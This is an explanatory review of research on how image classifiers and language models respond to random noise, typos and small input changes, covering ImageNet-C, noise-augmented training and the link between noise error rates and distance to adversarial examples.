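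A model can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Suppose a model's error rates under fog are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The model's corruption error is 300/400, or 75%. If the clean error rates are 25% for the model and 45% for AlexNet, fog adds a total of 175 percentage points to each model's error rates. The relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first, is 175/175, or 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the relative score hardly changed.

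They also built ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's answer flips under much smaller changes.

ImageNet-C is now a less informative test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections used to train recent models already contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures, so a good score may show only that a model has seen such pictures before. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and found much larger differences between models.

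Strong noise can also remove so much information from a photograph that nobody could tell what it shows, and then an error is not the model's fault. Li and colleagues therefore asked 19 people to sort the distorted pictures into 16 classes, giving them 2.5 seconds to view each one. The best models matched or beat the best people, so a picture that people cannot identify may still contain enough information for a model.

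### Typos and missing words

To test language models, researchers usually corrupt a random share r of the characters or words in a text. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured noise curves at 13 levels, from r = 0 to 0.5. They began with nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and scored each on how well its similarity ratings matched human ones. The curves followed

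score ≈ clean score × e^(−kr),

where k is the rate of decline. When the noise deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models. When it replaced characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Deleting 10% of the words therefore leaves about 86% of the clean score, while replacing 10% of the characters leaves between 42% and 57%.

The two rates disturb the text by different amounts, since replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. Tao and colleagues explain the differences between models by how each splits text into tokens. Deleting a word removes only its own tokens, while a typo often breaks a word into several unfamiliar tokens that depend on the model's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) likewise finds that typos tend to harm models more when their tokens are mostly whole words.

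Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in 18 language models, which differed more from one another under character noise than under missing words. For these models, they measured how far noise moved the predicted probabilities for the next token from the model's prediction on clean text, so the result doesn't show how often noise made the predictions wrong.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how small edits to the questions in six multiple-choice tests affected models' accuracy. A language model and human experts checked samples of the edits, and in 99.8% of the judged cases the question kept all the information needed to answer it. Edits to words, including typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.4 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

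These averages use the most harmful edit on each test, so they overstate the usual effect. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. However, each result came from one run, and models with similar scores can swap places by chance.

Writing out the reasoning only partly protects a model from noise. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss of accuracy under three kinds of word edit from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the older GPT-4o reasoned step by step and solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only 70% after letter swaps at a rate of 10%. The test had just 100 problems, but the 20-point fall is more than three standard errors.

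A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses when noise is added. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 requests to a digital assistant, with and without one random set of typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, and lost 11.7 points with the typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 25.9. Because the test used only 500 requests and one set of typos, the 1.3-point loss could easily be off by a point or more, but the large gaps are probably real. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model that led another by 1.2 points on clean English text fell 2.7 points behind it under the heaviest noise.

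The evidence is mixed on whether larger models withstand typos better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typos changed 16% of answers from the model with 0.8 billion weights and 8% from a related model with 4 billion. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that realistic keyboard slips in several languages clearly reduced the performance of both small and large models. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, but found no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The paper attributes the lack of a trend to the difficulty of the questions. Another possible reason is that a model already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

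### Patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how small edits to patients' messages change the medical advice that language models give. They used health questions from Reddit and summaries of cancer patients, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. Some of their nine edits inserted typos or extra spaces. Others changed the patient's gender or made the language more uncertain or colourful.

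Four models, including GPT-4, answered each message three times. One of them, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each answer advised managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or using a resource such as a laboratory test. Because a language model can give different answers to the same message, Gourabathina and colleagues also sampled new answers to the original messages, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate.

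Typos changed the models' advice about managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than resampling did. Extra spaces changed it 6.4 points more often, and colourful language 12.9 points more often. Overall accuracy, measured against clinicians' answers, did not change, but the models wrongly withdrew care more often. Errors in advice to stay at home rose by 1.8 points with typos and 3.1 points with extra spaces. In a separate test of diagnosis, which included simulated conversations, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points.

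MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the study's figure counts changes both towards and away from self-management. Changes towards self-management rose by about 4.6 points on average.

Resampling shows that an edit changed the advice, but not that the edit's meaning caused the change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers flipped. When they reworded one sentence instead, 14.1% flipped. In another test, rewording more of the text caused more flips, so they recommend comparing any edit with a rewording of about the same size that keeps the meaning.

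Yang and colleagues applied this control to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a follow-up by the MIT group that compares models with clinicians. Only five of 120 statistical tests found a larger effect than rewording did, all for colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models. Resampling alone was a much less strict control, since 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the variation between repeated answers disappeared when compared with rewording. The reanalysis used only 100 patient cases, so it could have missed small effects, and it did not include typos or extra spaces.

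## Does training on one kind of noise help against other disturbances?

Training on noise reliably helps against the same noise. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether it also helps against other disturbances, such as blur, fog or a different kind of noise. Their experiments used networks that are now old, but the likely causes of the disagreement still matter to anyone choosing a training method.

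### Three experiments from 2018 to 2020

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to the guessing rate of about 6% on uniform noise.

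Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Two more networks learned to handle eight distortions at once but scored only 11% to 14% on the one kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

These distortions were extreme, so the experiment is weak evidence about milder noise. Salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and the pictures with uniform noise were also greyscale and had 30% of their normal contrast.

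In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, another image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet with added noise, drawing σ between 0 and 0.4. They tested it on most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and average accuracy on the nine that were not noise rose from 46.4% to 49.4%. Accuracy on one kind of blur rose from 26.4% to 39.4%, but it fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on low contrast. The drop on low-contrast images was larger for CIFAR-10, where training with σ up to 0.1 cut accuracy from 92.2% to 58.9%.

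Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a more positive result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. The best noise level was about σ = 0.5. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, excluding its three noise corruptions, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Drawing σ from five weaker levels gave only 45.2%. They chose σ using ImageNet-C results, so the 47.1% is probably slightly inflated.

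### How large was the disagreement?

Rusak and colleagues also tried their method on Inception v3, which allows a closer comparison. They trained with σ fixed at 0.4, which was Ford and colleagues' maximum. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the public ImageNet-C files.

| Training | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, no noise | 35.2 | 39.4 |
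| Ford and colleagues, with noise | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues, no noise | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Rusak and colleagues, with noise | 59.9 | 46.9 |

On the twelve other corruptions, the gains were 4.0 and 4.9 points, so the two groups' results differed much less than their conclusions suggest. The results differed mainly on the noise corruptions, where the gains were about 4 and 20 points.

Image compression explains part of this. The public files are JPEGs, and compression slightly changes their noise. When Ford and colleagues added the corruptions directly, without compression, their noise-trained network averaged 67.1% on the noise corruptions instead of 38.9%. It's less clear why Rusak and colleagues' network coped so much better with the compressed files. Unlike Ford and colleagues, they started from a trained network, kept half the images clean and fixed σ. They found that fine-tuning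 ResNet-50 worked better than training it from scratch, but this doesn't show how much each difference contributed on Inception v3.

Compression also hides the harm that noise training does on fog and contrast. In Ford and colleagues' tests on the compressed files, noise training left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 52% on fog and 36% on contrast. Compression had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on fog by 7.6 points but the noise-trained network's by only 1.7, which removed the ordinary network's advantage. Rusak and colleagues also used the compressed files, and noise training still lowered their ResNet-50's accuracy on fog from 46% to 44%, while accuracy on low contrast stayed at 39%. Tests on uncompressed images might have shown more harm.

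### Fine detail, fog and contrast

A photograph can be described as a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up its large, smooth areas and high frequencies its fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural photographs are much weaker at high frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first. Training with this noise teaches a network to rely less on that detail, just as noise flattened the straight-line model most in directions where the data hardly varied.

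Training on noise helps with corruptions that mainly damage fine detail. In Rusak and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on pixelated images and from 53% to 62% on heavily compressed ones. Fog, however, adds a smooth haze, which changes the low frequencies that a noise-trained network depends on. Low contrast shrinks every difference between pixels, so real edges can become as faint as the noise that the network has learned to ignore. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, noise training cut accuracy from 9.7% to 2.8% on uncompressed images at the strongest contrast setting.

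If this explanation is right, noise with a different pattern should help against different corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on images with snow was 36% when the second network had to treat each pixel independently, about the same as with Gaussian noise. It rose to 39% when neighbouring pixels could vary together, as they do in a snowflake.

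Another approach is to leave part of each image clean. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added Gaussian noise only to a randomly placed square. The rest of the image kept its fine detail, which the network could still learn to use. Networks trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on test images with the low frequencies removed, while networks trained with noise over the whole image did worse.

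The table shows their results for ResNet-200, a larger version of ResNet-50. The fog and contrast columns give errors on the compressed files as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.6 | 49.7 | 65.8 |
| Noise on the whole image | 78.7 | 52.5 | 69.9 |
| Noise on a patch | 78.7 | 47.6 | 62.7 |

Adding noise in patches also lowered the average error score on uncompressed images, excluding noise corruptions, by about 7%, while adding noise to the whole image lowered it by less than 1%. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose their settings using clean images and Gaussian noise, so they didn't tune the method to fog or contrast.

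### Overfitting to the strength of the noise

A network can also become too specialised in one noise level. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.05 added to every image (*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*). Its average loss was lowest on test images with almost that much noise, and higher on images with either more noise or less, including clean ones.

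This happens because random noise in high dimensions has a nearly constant length, here about 2.8. The noisy training images therefore lie in a thin shell around each original photograph, and the training loss doesn't directly control what the network does with images closer to the photograph than the shell.

Keeping some images clean largely fixed the problem. A network trained with noise of σ = 0.1 on half its images scored 85.0% on corrupted images, compared with 80.5% for one trained only on noisy images and 74.6% for one trained without noise. This supports Rusak and colleagues' use of half-clean batches. It explains less about Ford and colleagues' results, because they varied σ, so their training also included weak noise. Fog and contrast remained a problem, and every training method Kireev and colleagues compared reduced accuracy on both.

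Later work with larger training sets makes the 2018 result look less fundamental. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a comparison of 52 networks on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, while architecture and training method had little systematic effect.

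### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Kireev and colleagues mixed clean and noisy images within each batch. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (July 2026), Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari instead alternated between clean and noisy epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. In their main experiments, about one epoch in every five or six used only noisy images, and the rest used only clean ones. A sudden switch to noisy images can cause very large changes to the weights, so they scaled the gradients in noisy epochs to 0.4 times the typical gradient length in the last clean epoch.

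They trained a WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet categories, and tests performance outside the training distribution.

| Network | Training noise | Clean images | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions | ImageNet-R |
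|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | None | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 | – |
| WideResNet | Gaussian | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | – |
| WideResNet | Salt-and-pepper | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.8 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Salt-and-pepper | 25.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 61.8 |
| ViT | None | 20.1 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
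| ViT | Salt-and-pepper | 20.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 54.7 |

Training with either kind of noise lowered every average error. Unlike in the earlier experiments, it also slightly lowered the errors on fog and low contrast. With Gaussian noise, for example, the ViT's error fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on fog and from 81.8% to 79.3% on low contrast.

The smaller gains should be treated with caution, because a separate test with apparently the same CIFAR-100 settings gave corruption errors of 46.3% for Gaussian noise and 50.4% for salt-and-pepper noise, each about a percentage point from the value in the table. The ResNet-50 trained without noise also had an oddly high corruption error of 89%, compared with 61% for Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 on the same benchmark, so the ImageNet results are best compared only with one another.

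The results depended heavily on how often noise was used in training. On CIFAR-100, training with Gaussian noise in every epoch gave a clean error of 43.4%. Adding noise only every other epoch cut this to 28.3% and gave the lowest corruption error, 42.3%. Adding it less often lowered the clean error further, to about 25%, but raised the corruption error.

Wiemann and colleagues think that noisy epochs push the weights out of sharp minima and clean epochs then refine them. In a comparison of seven training schedules, alternating noisy and clean epochs gave the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. None of the seven mixed clean and noisy images in every batch, as Rusak and colleagues did, so the benefit may come from training on both kinds of image rather than from alternating between them.

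Gaussian noise also helped when combined with AugMix, which trains on blends of several altered versions of each image. AugMix alone lowered the corruption error on CIFAR-100 from 52.6% to 36.9%, much more than noise alone did. Adding noise to AugMix lowered it further, to 35.3%.

### Why salt-and-pepper noise has a first-order effect

Suppose salt-and-pepper noise affects each pixel with probability p, turning it black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. A pixel with value x then has an average value of x + p(½ − x). For x = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the average is 0.86, so the noise pulls this bright pixel towards grey. Gaussian noise leaves the average at 0.9.

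Using a Taylor expansion, Wiemann and colleagues derive

average loss ≈ clean loss + p Σ (½ − xᵢ)gᵢ + (p/2) Σ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²)hᵢ,

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to pixel i. With Gaussian noise, as shown earlier, only a curvature term remains. With salt-and-pepper noise, the slope term is zero for mid-grey pixels and has the most weight for black and white ones.

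Wiemann and colleagues call the slope term a Jacobian penalty, but it can be negative, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make the slopes smaller. Moving every pixel a fraction p of the way towards mid-grey reduces the image's contrast by that fraction, so to first order, training with salt-and-pepper noise acts like training on images with slightly lower contrast.

The formula is only a rough guide at high noise levels. It assumes small changes, but a black pixel that turns white crosses the whole brightness range. The derivation also drops terms proportional to p², which is 0.42 at the strongest setting, p = 0.65. Clipping the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1, as Rusak and colleagues did, means that Gaussian noise no longer averages zero. At σ = 0.5, clipping lowers the average value of a white pixel to about 0.8.

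### Why did the best noise differ between networks?

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 generally did better when trained with salt-and-pepper noise, and the ViT did better with Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to how the networks process images. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 first combines neighbouring pixels, so it can come to depend on small local details. Salt-and-pepper noise makes those details unreliable by destroying individual pixels. A ViT divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, so it can depend on faint patterns spread across the image. Gaussian noise hides these patterns by disturbing every patch.

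They support this with maps of the image areas the networks relied on in a few examples. After training with noise, ResNet-50 relied on a larger part of the object, and the ViT relied more on the object and less on its surroundings.

The CIFAR-100 results don't fit this explanation well. WideResNet is also convolutional, but its corruption error was lower with Gaussian noise, even when the noise corruptions were excluded. The training algorithm is another possible cause. Wiemann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent but used a different algorithm, AdamW, for WideResNet and the ViT. Training ResNet-50 with AdamW and both kinds of noise would help separate the two explanations.

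## Does withstanding random noise show that a model is not fragile?

A model that passes a noise test can still be fooled by small changes to its input. A network can classify almost every noisy copy of a photograph correctly and still misclassify it after a change a tenth as large in the right direction. Failing the test is more informative, because errors under noise usually mean that a much smaller change can also cause an error.

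### Average, worst-case and accelerating harm

An engineer can estimate a model's average fragility directly by testing it on repeated draws of random noise. Its worst-case fragility depends on the distance d from a correctly classified photograph to the nearest point in the error set. To find that point, the engineer needs an attack, a program that searches for changes that make the model err.

The mathematics of accelerating fragility, in which harm grows faster than the disturbance, comes from finance. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) uses the example of a coffee cup, which takes thousands of small knocks in daily use. If each knock did harm in proportion to its size, the total would have broken the cup long ago. One large shock must therefore do more harm than many small ones that add up to the same size.

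Their definition uses two averages. The first, s, is the average shortfall of an outcome below a central value, counting better outcomes as zero. The second, ξ, is the part of that shortfall due to outcomes worse than some threshold K. Fragility at K is the derivative ∂ξ/∂s, which measures how fast the loss from very bad outcomes grows as ordinary variation grows. If the outcome is Gaussian and K is three standard deviations below the centre, increasing the spread by 10% makes ξ 2.4 times as large.

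Often the outcome depends on an outside source of stress, as damage to a house depends on earthquakes, and the response is the outcome as a function of that stress. Taleb and Douady prove that the outcome is more fragile than the stress exactly when a weighted sum of the response's second derivatives is negative. For thresholds far enough from the centre, the weights are positive in the tail, so a response that curves downwards there adds fragility. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) gives a simpler version of the result, in which the extra tail harm from more variability is proportional to the concavity of the response.

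In a machine-learning model, the harm is the loss, so a loss that curves upwards is dangerous. As explained earlier, small noise raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures along each input.

A noise test at low σ therefore measures how quickly harm accelerates close to the input, averaged over directions. It can't detect a sudden increase in harm further away. A count of mistakes is an extreme case, because it is zero everywhere near a correctly classified photograph, so its curvature there is also zero, but it jumps to one at the boundary of the error set.

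### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that boundary is flat, like a wall. Noise pushes the photograph in thousands of directions, but only the push towards the wall matters. That push is a single Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The noisy copy crosses the wall if the number exceeds d, so the error rate is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Ford and colleagues turn this round to get the distance from the error rate:

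d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. Noise at that σ typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 5.5, about 24 times as far.

Now keep the wall at 0.23 and change the noise. The "fatal step" in the table is the shortest change that causes a mistake.

| Noise level σ | Typical length of the noise | Length relative to the fatal step | Noisy copies misclassified |
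|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11.1 | 48 times | 12% |
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 24 times | 1% |
| 0.07 | 3.9 | 17 times | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 12 times | 2 in a million |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 9.5 times | 3 in a billion |

At σ = 0.04, the noise is still more than nine times as long as the shortest step that causes an error, but an engineer would need over 300 million draws to expect a single mistake. The model would pass any ordinary noise test, even though the nearest error is just as close as before. The table also shows that raising σ by a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.05, multiplies the error rate by more than 500.

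### Do real networks behave like this?

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps towards higher loss. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. The biggest exception was a network trained on examples produced by an attack (adversarial training). Its errors were further away than the formula predicted from its error rate under noise.

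The formula can be far off for individual images. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error 0.25 away from the photograph, and an attack found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error only 0.024 away, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues don't report how many did.

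They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If noise of level σ causes an error with probability below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(error rate), whatever the shape of the error set. The distance equals this maximum when the boundary is flat and is smaller for every other shape.

The theorem concerns noisy images, but the usual worry is about clean ones. In principle, an error set could surround a clean photograph at a distance of 5 in every direction. Noise of length 5.5 would then nearly always cause a mistake, but no change shorter than 5 could. Tests on handwritten digits showed a milder mismatch between resisting small changes and resisting noise. A network adversarially trained to resist small changes to each pixel scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, while an ordinary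 one scored 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute the lower score to a decision boundary that is far from flat, because the network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white.

With that exception, noise is a quick way to check claimed defences. Researchers had published several methods that seemed to stop attacks on ImageNet classifiers, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image. Later work showed that these methods only kept the attack from finding useful gradients, without removing the errors. None of the methods that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given researchers immediate reason to doubt them.

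### Two thousand draws that find nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, approach the same geometry from the other side. They assume that an error is close and ask how often noise would find it. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d, and a program draws changes uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least d. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

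½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ if r is five times d, and about 10⁻⁷ if r is ten times d. The limit shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows, because a random change spreads its length over more harmless directions.

To measure the effect, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. For every correctly classified image, they calculated the direction in which the loss rises fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction, up to a length of 5, that changed the network's answer. They then applied 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 and 10 times the length of that step. They counted the network as fooled on an image if any of the 2,000 changed its answer.

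They repeated this on Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs, and two ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The table gives percentages for images outside the training set. The last three columns cover only images for which the attack worked. All figures except those for ImageNet are medians over pairs of classes.

| Images | Attack worked | Fooled by noise, 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
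| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| Traffic signs | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4 |

ImageNet has by far the largest images, with 150,528 input values each, and noise did least there, as the theorem predicts.

Even the 40.6% overstates how often noise causes mistakes, because an image was counted if just one of 2,000 random changes fooled the network. In one example, 83 of the 2,000 changes fooled the network on a photograph of a cat, and only four did on a photograph of an aeroplane. The figure is also the median of just nine pairs. Across all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the results at ten times range from 5% to 59%, with a median of 29%.

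These results don't contradict Ford and colleagues. Noise that causes errors on 1% of copies gives away a nearby boundary, and noise that causes none leaves its position largely unknown. If 2,000 draws at σ = 0.1 produce no mistakes, the error rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary must be at least 0.30 away. A million draws without a mistake would raise that only to 0.45. More noise is a better way to look further than more draws, as long as the boundary really is flat. (Randomised smoothing avoids that assumption by changing the model, as the next section explains.)

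Random noise easily causes errors when there is no gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues imagine a ball cut in half, with each half filled by one class and the cut as the boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any such cut. They prove that random changes equal in length to the ball's radius alter at least 12% of answers, even when the number of dimensions is enormous. If a small fixed gap separates the halves, that share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions increases. A classifier with a small margin can therefore look much more stable under random noise than one with none, although an attacker can still cross the margin easily.

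### How flat is the boundary?

The theorem assumes a flat boundary, which the measurements can test. When the noise is ten times as long as the fatal step, it crosses a flat boundary only if its component towards the boundary is at least about 5.5 standard deviations. The chance of that is roughly 1.5 in 100 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should fool the network on about 3 images in 100,000. Sutton and colleagues measured 41%. When the noise is five times as long as the fatal step, there should be practically no failures if the boundary is flat, but they measured 2.6%.

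Part of the gap probably comes from the attack. It searched along a single direction, so the step it found is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. The overestimate needn't be large. If the true distance were 63% of the measured one, a flat boundary would produce failures on 41% of images at ten times. Matching the 2.6% at five times would require a true distance of 38% of the measured one, so the overestimate would have to vary between images. Ford and colleagues used a stronger, multi-step attack, which may be why their results lie closer to the flat prediction.

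The boundary may also bend towards the image. A gentle bend has little effect on a short step in one direction, but noise moves the image in all 3,072 directions at once, so the effects of the bend add up. Their total grows with the square of the noise's length. Suppose the bend is equal in every direction and shortens the step needed to cause an error by 0.4%. The bend affects noise ten times as long as that step 100 times as much, which is enough to carry the average noisy copy 37% of the way to the boundary. A test of 2,000 draws would then find an error about 41% of the time. This effect depends on the sum of curvatures, which also sets the average rise in loss under small noise.

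The differences between pairs of classes fit this explanation. If the boundary were flat, how often noise fools the network would depend only on the ratio of the noise's length to the fatal step. But noise ten times as long as the fatal step fooled the network on 6% to 7% of images in the three pairs with an average fatal step below 0.7, and on 41% to 45% in the four pairs with an average above 1.1. A bend of fixed strength matters more when the noise and the fatal step are both longer. However, a poor attack could produce a similar pattern, because it would overestimate the fatal step on images where it missed a closer error. A rerun with a stronger attack would help separate the two explanations.

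Sutton and colleagues conclude that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions. This is a fair summary at two and five times the length of the step that changes the model's classification. At ten times that length, the boundary is either closer than they measured or less flat than their simplest theorem assumes. They also prove more general results for curved boundaries, but with weaker limits.

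### What larger images change

If the change needed to fool a model stays about the same length while images grow, the change to each pixel must shrink. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this with the same kinds of image at different resolutions. In one comparison, the mean squared change per value that an attack needed fell from 0.000667 at a width of 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 pixels.

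That is a 15-fold fall, but the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. The total length of the change therefore grew by about 60%, while the length of random noise at a fixed σ would have grown more than sixfold. The gap between random and worst-case disturbances widened mainly because the noise got longer.

The paper does not establish what causes the trend, which could be high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the way neural networks draw boundaries. It also finds that real images violate the assumptions behind some general proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable, because the images of each class occupy a small region instead of spreading out.

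### Does training with noise move the errors away?

Sutton and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks with a random number between −a and a added to every pixel value. The table gives medians over the nine pairs, calculated from their results on test images.

| Training noise a | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack worked (%) | Average fatal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 90.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 0.59 |
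| 0.5 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 84.0 | 97.1 | 1.05 |

Weak noise brought the errors closer, while strong noise moved them slightly further away but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Even that gain in distance is doubtful, because the average distance excludes images the network already gets wrong. Images near the boundary are the most likely to be excluded, which raises the average.

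Ford and colleagues found more benefit from training with noise. It increased the average distance to the nearest error in their experiments, though less than adversarial training did. They used a larger network and varied σ from zero upwards, so the network also trained on nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues used noise of nearly the same length for every image, which Kireev and colleagues found can make a network too specialised in one noise level.

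*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison of 229 trained models, supports the pessimistic view of worst-case safety. It measures both accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random change to the input leaves a correct answer unchanged. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.03 or 0.12 in either direction.

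| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.12 | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| With uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

The noise-trained network kept 99% of its correct answers under weak noise but none under attack. A test with noise that weak could not have distinguished it from the adversarially trained network, which still got nearly half of the attacked images right.

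Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides resistance to random noise "for free", and they tentatively suggest that engineers may have little need for separate methods for noise. Their survival rates make the result look more favourable than it is, because they leave out images that a network gets wrong before anyone adds noise. Multiplying a survival rate by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all images that the network gets right under noise. At the weak noise level, the noise-trained network gets about 93% right and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At the strong level, the figures are 66% and 80%. A network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches about 80% at the strong level, with a clean accuracy of 93.3%. An engineer who expects only random disturbances may still prefer training with noise.

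### Aiming between the average and the worst case

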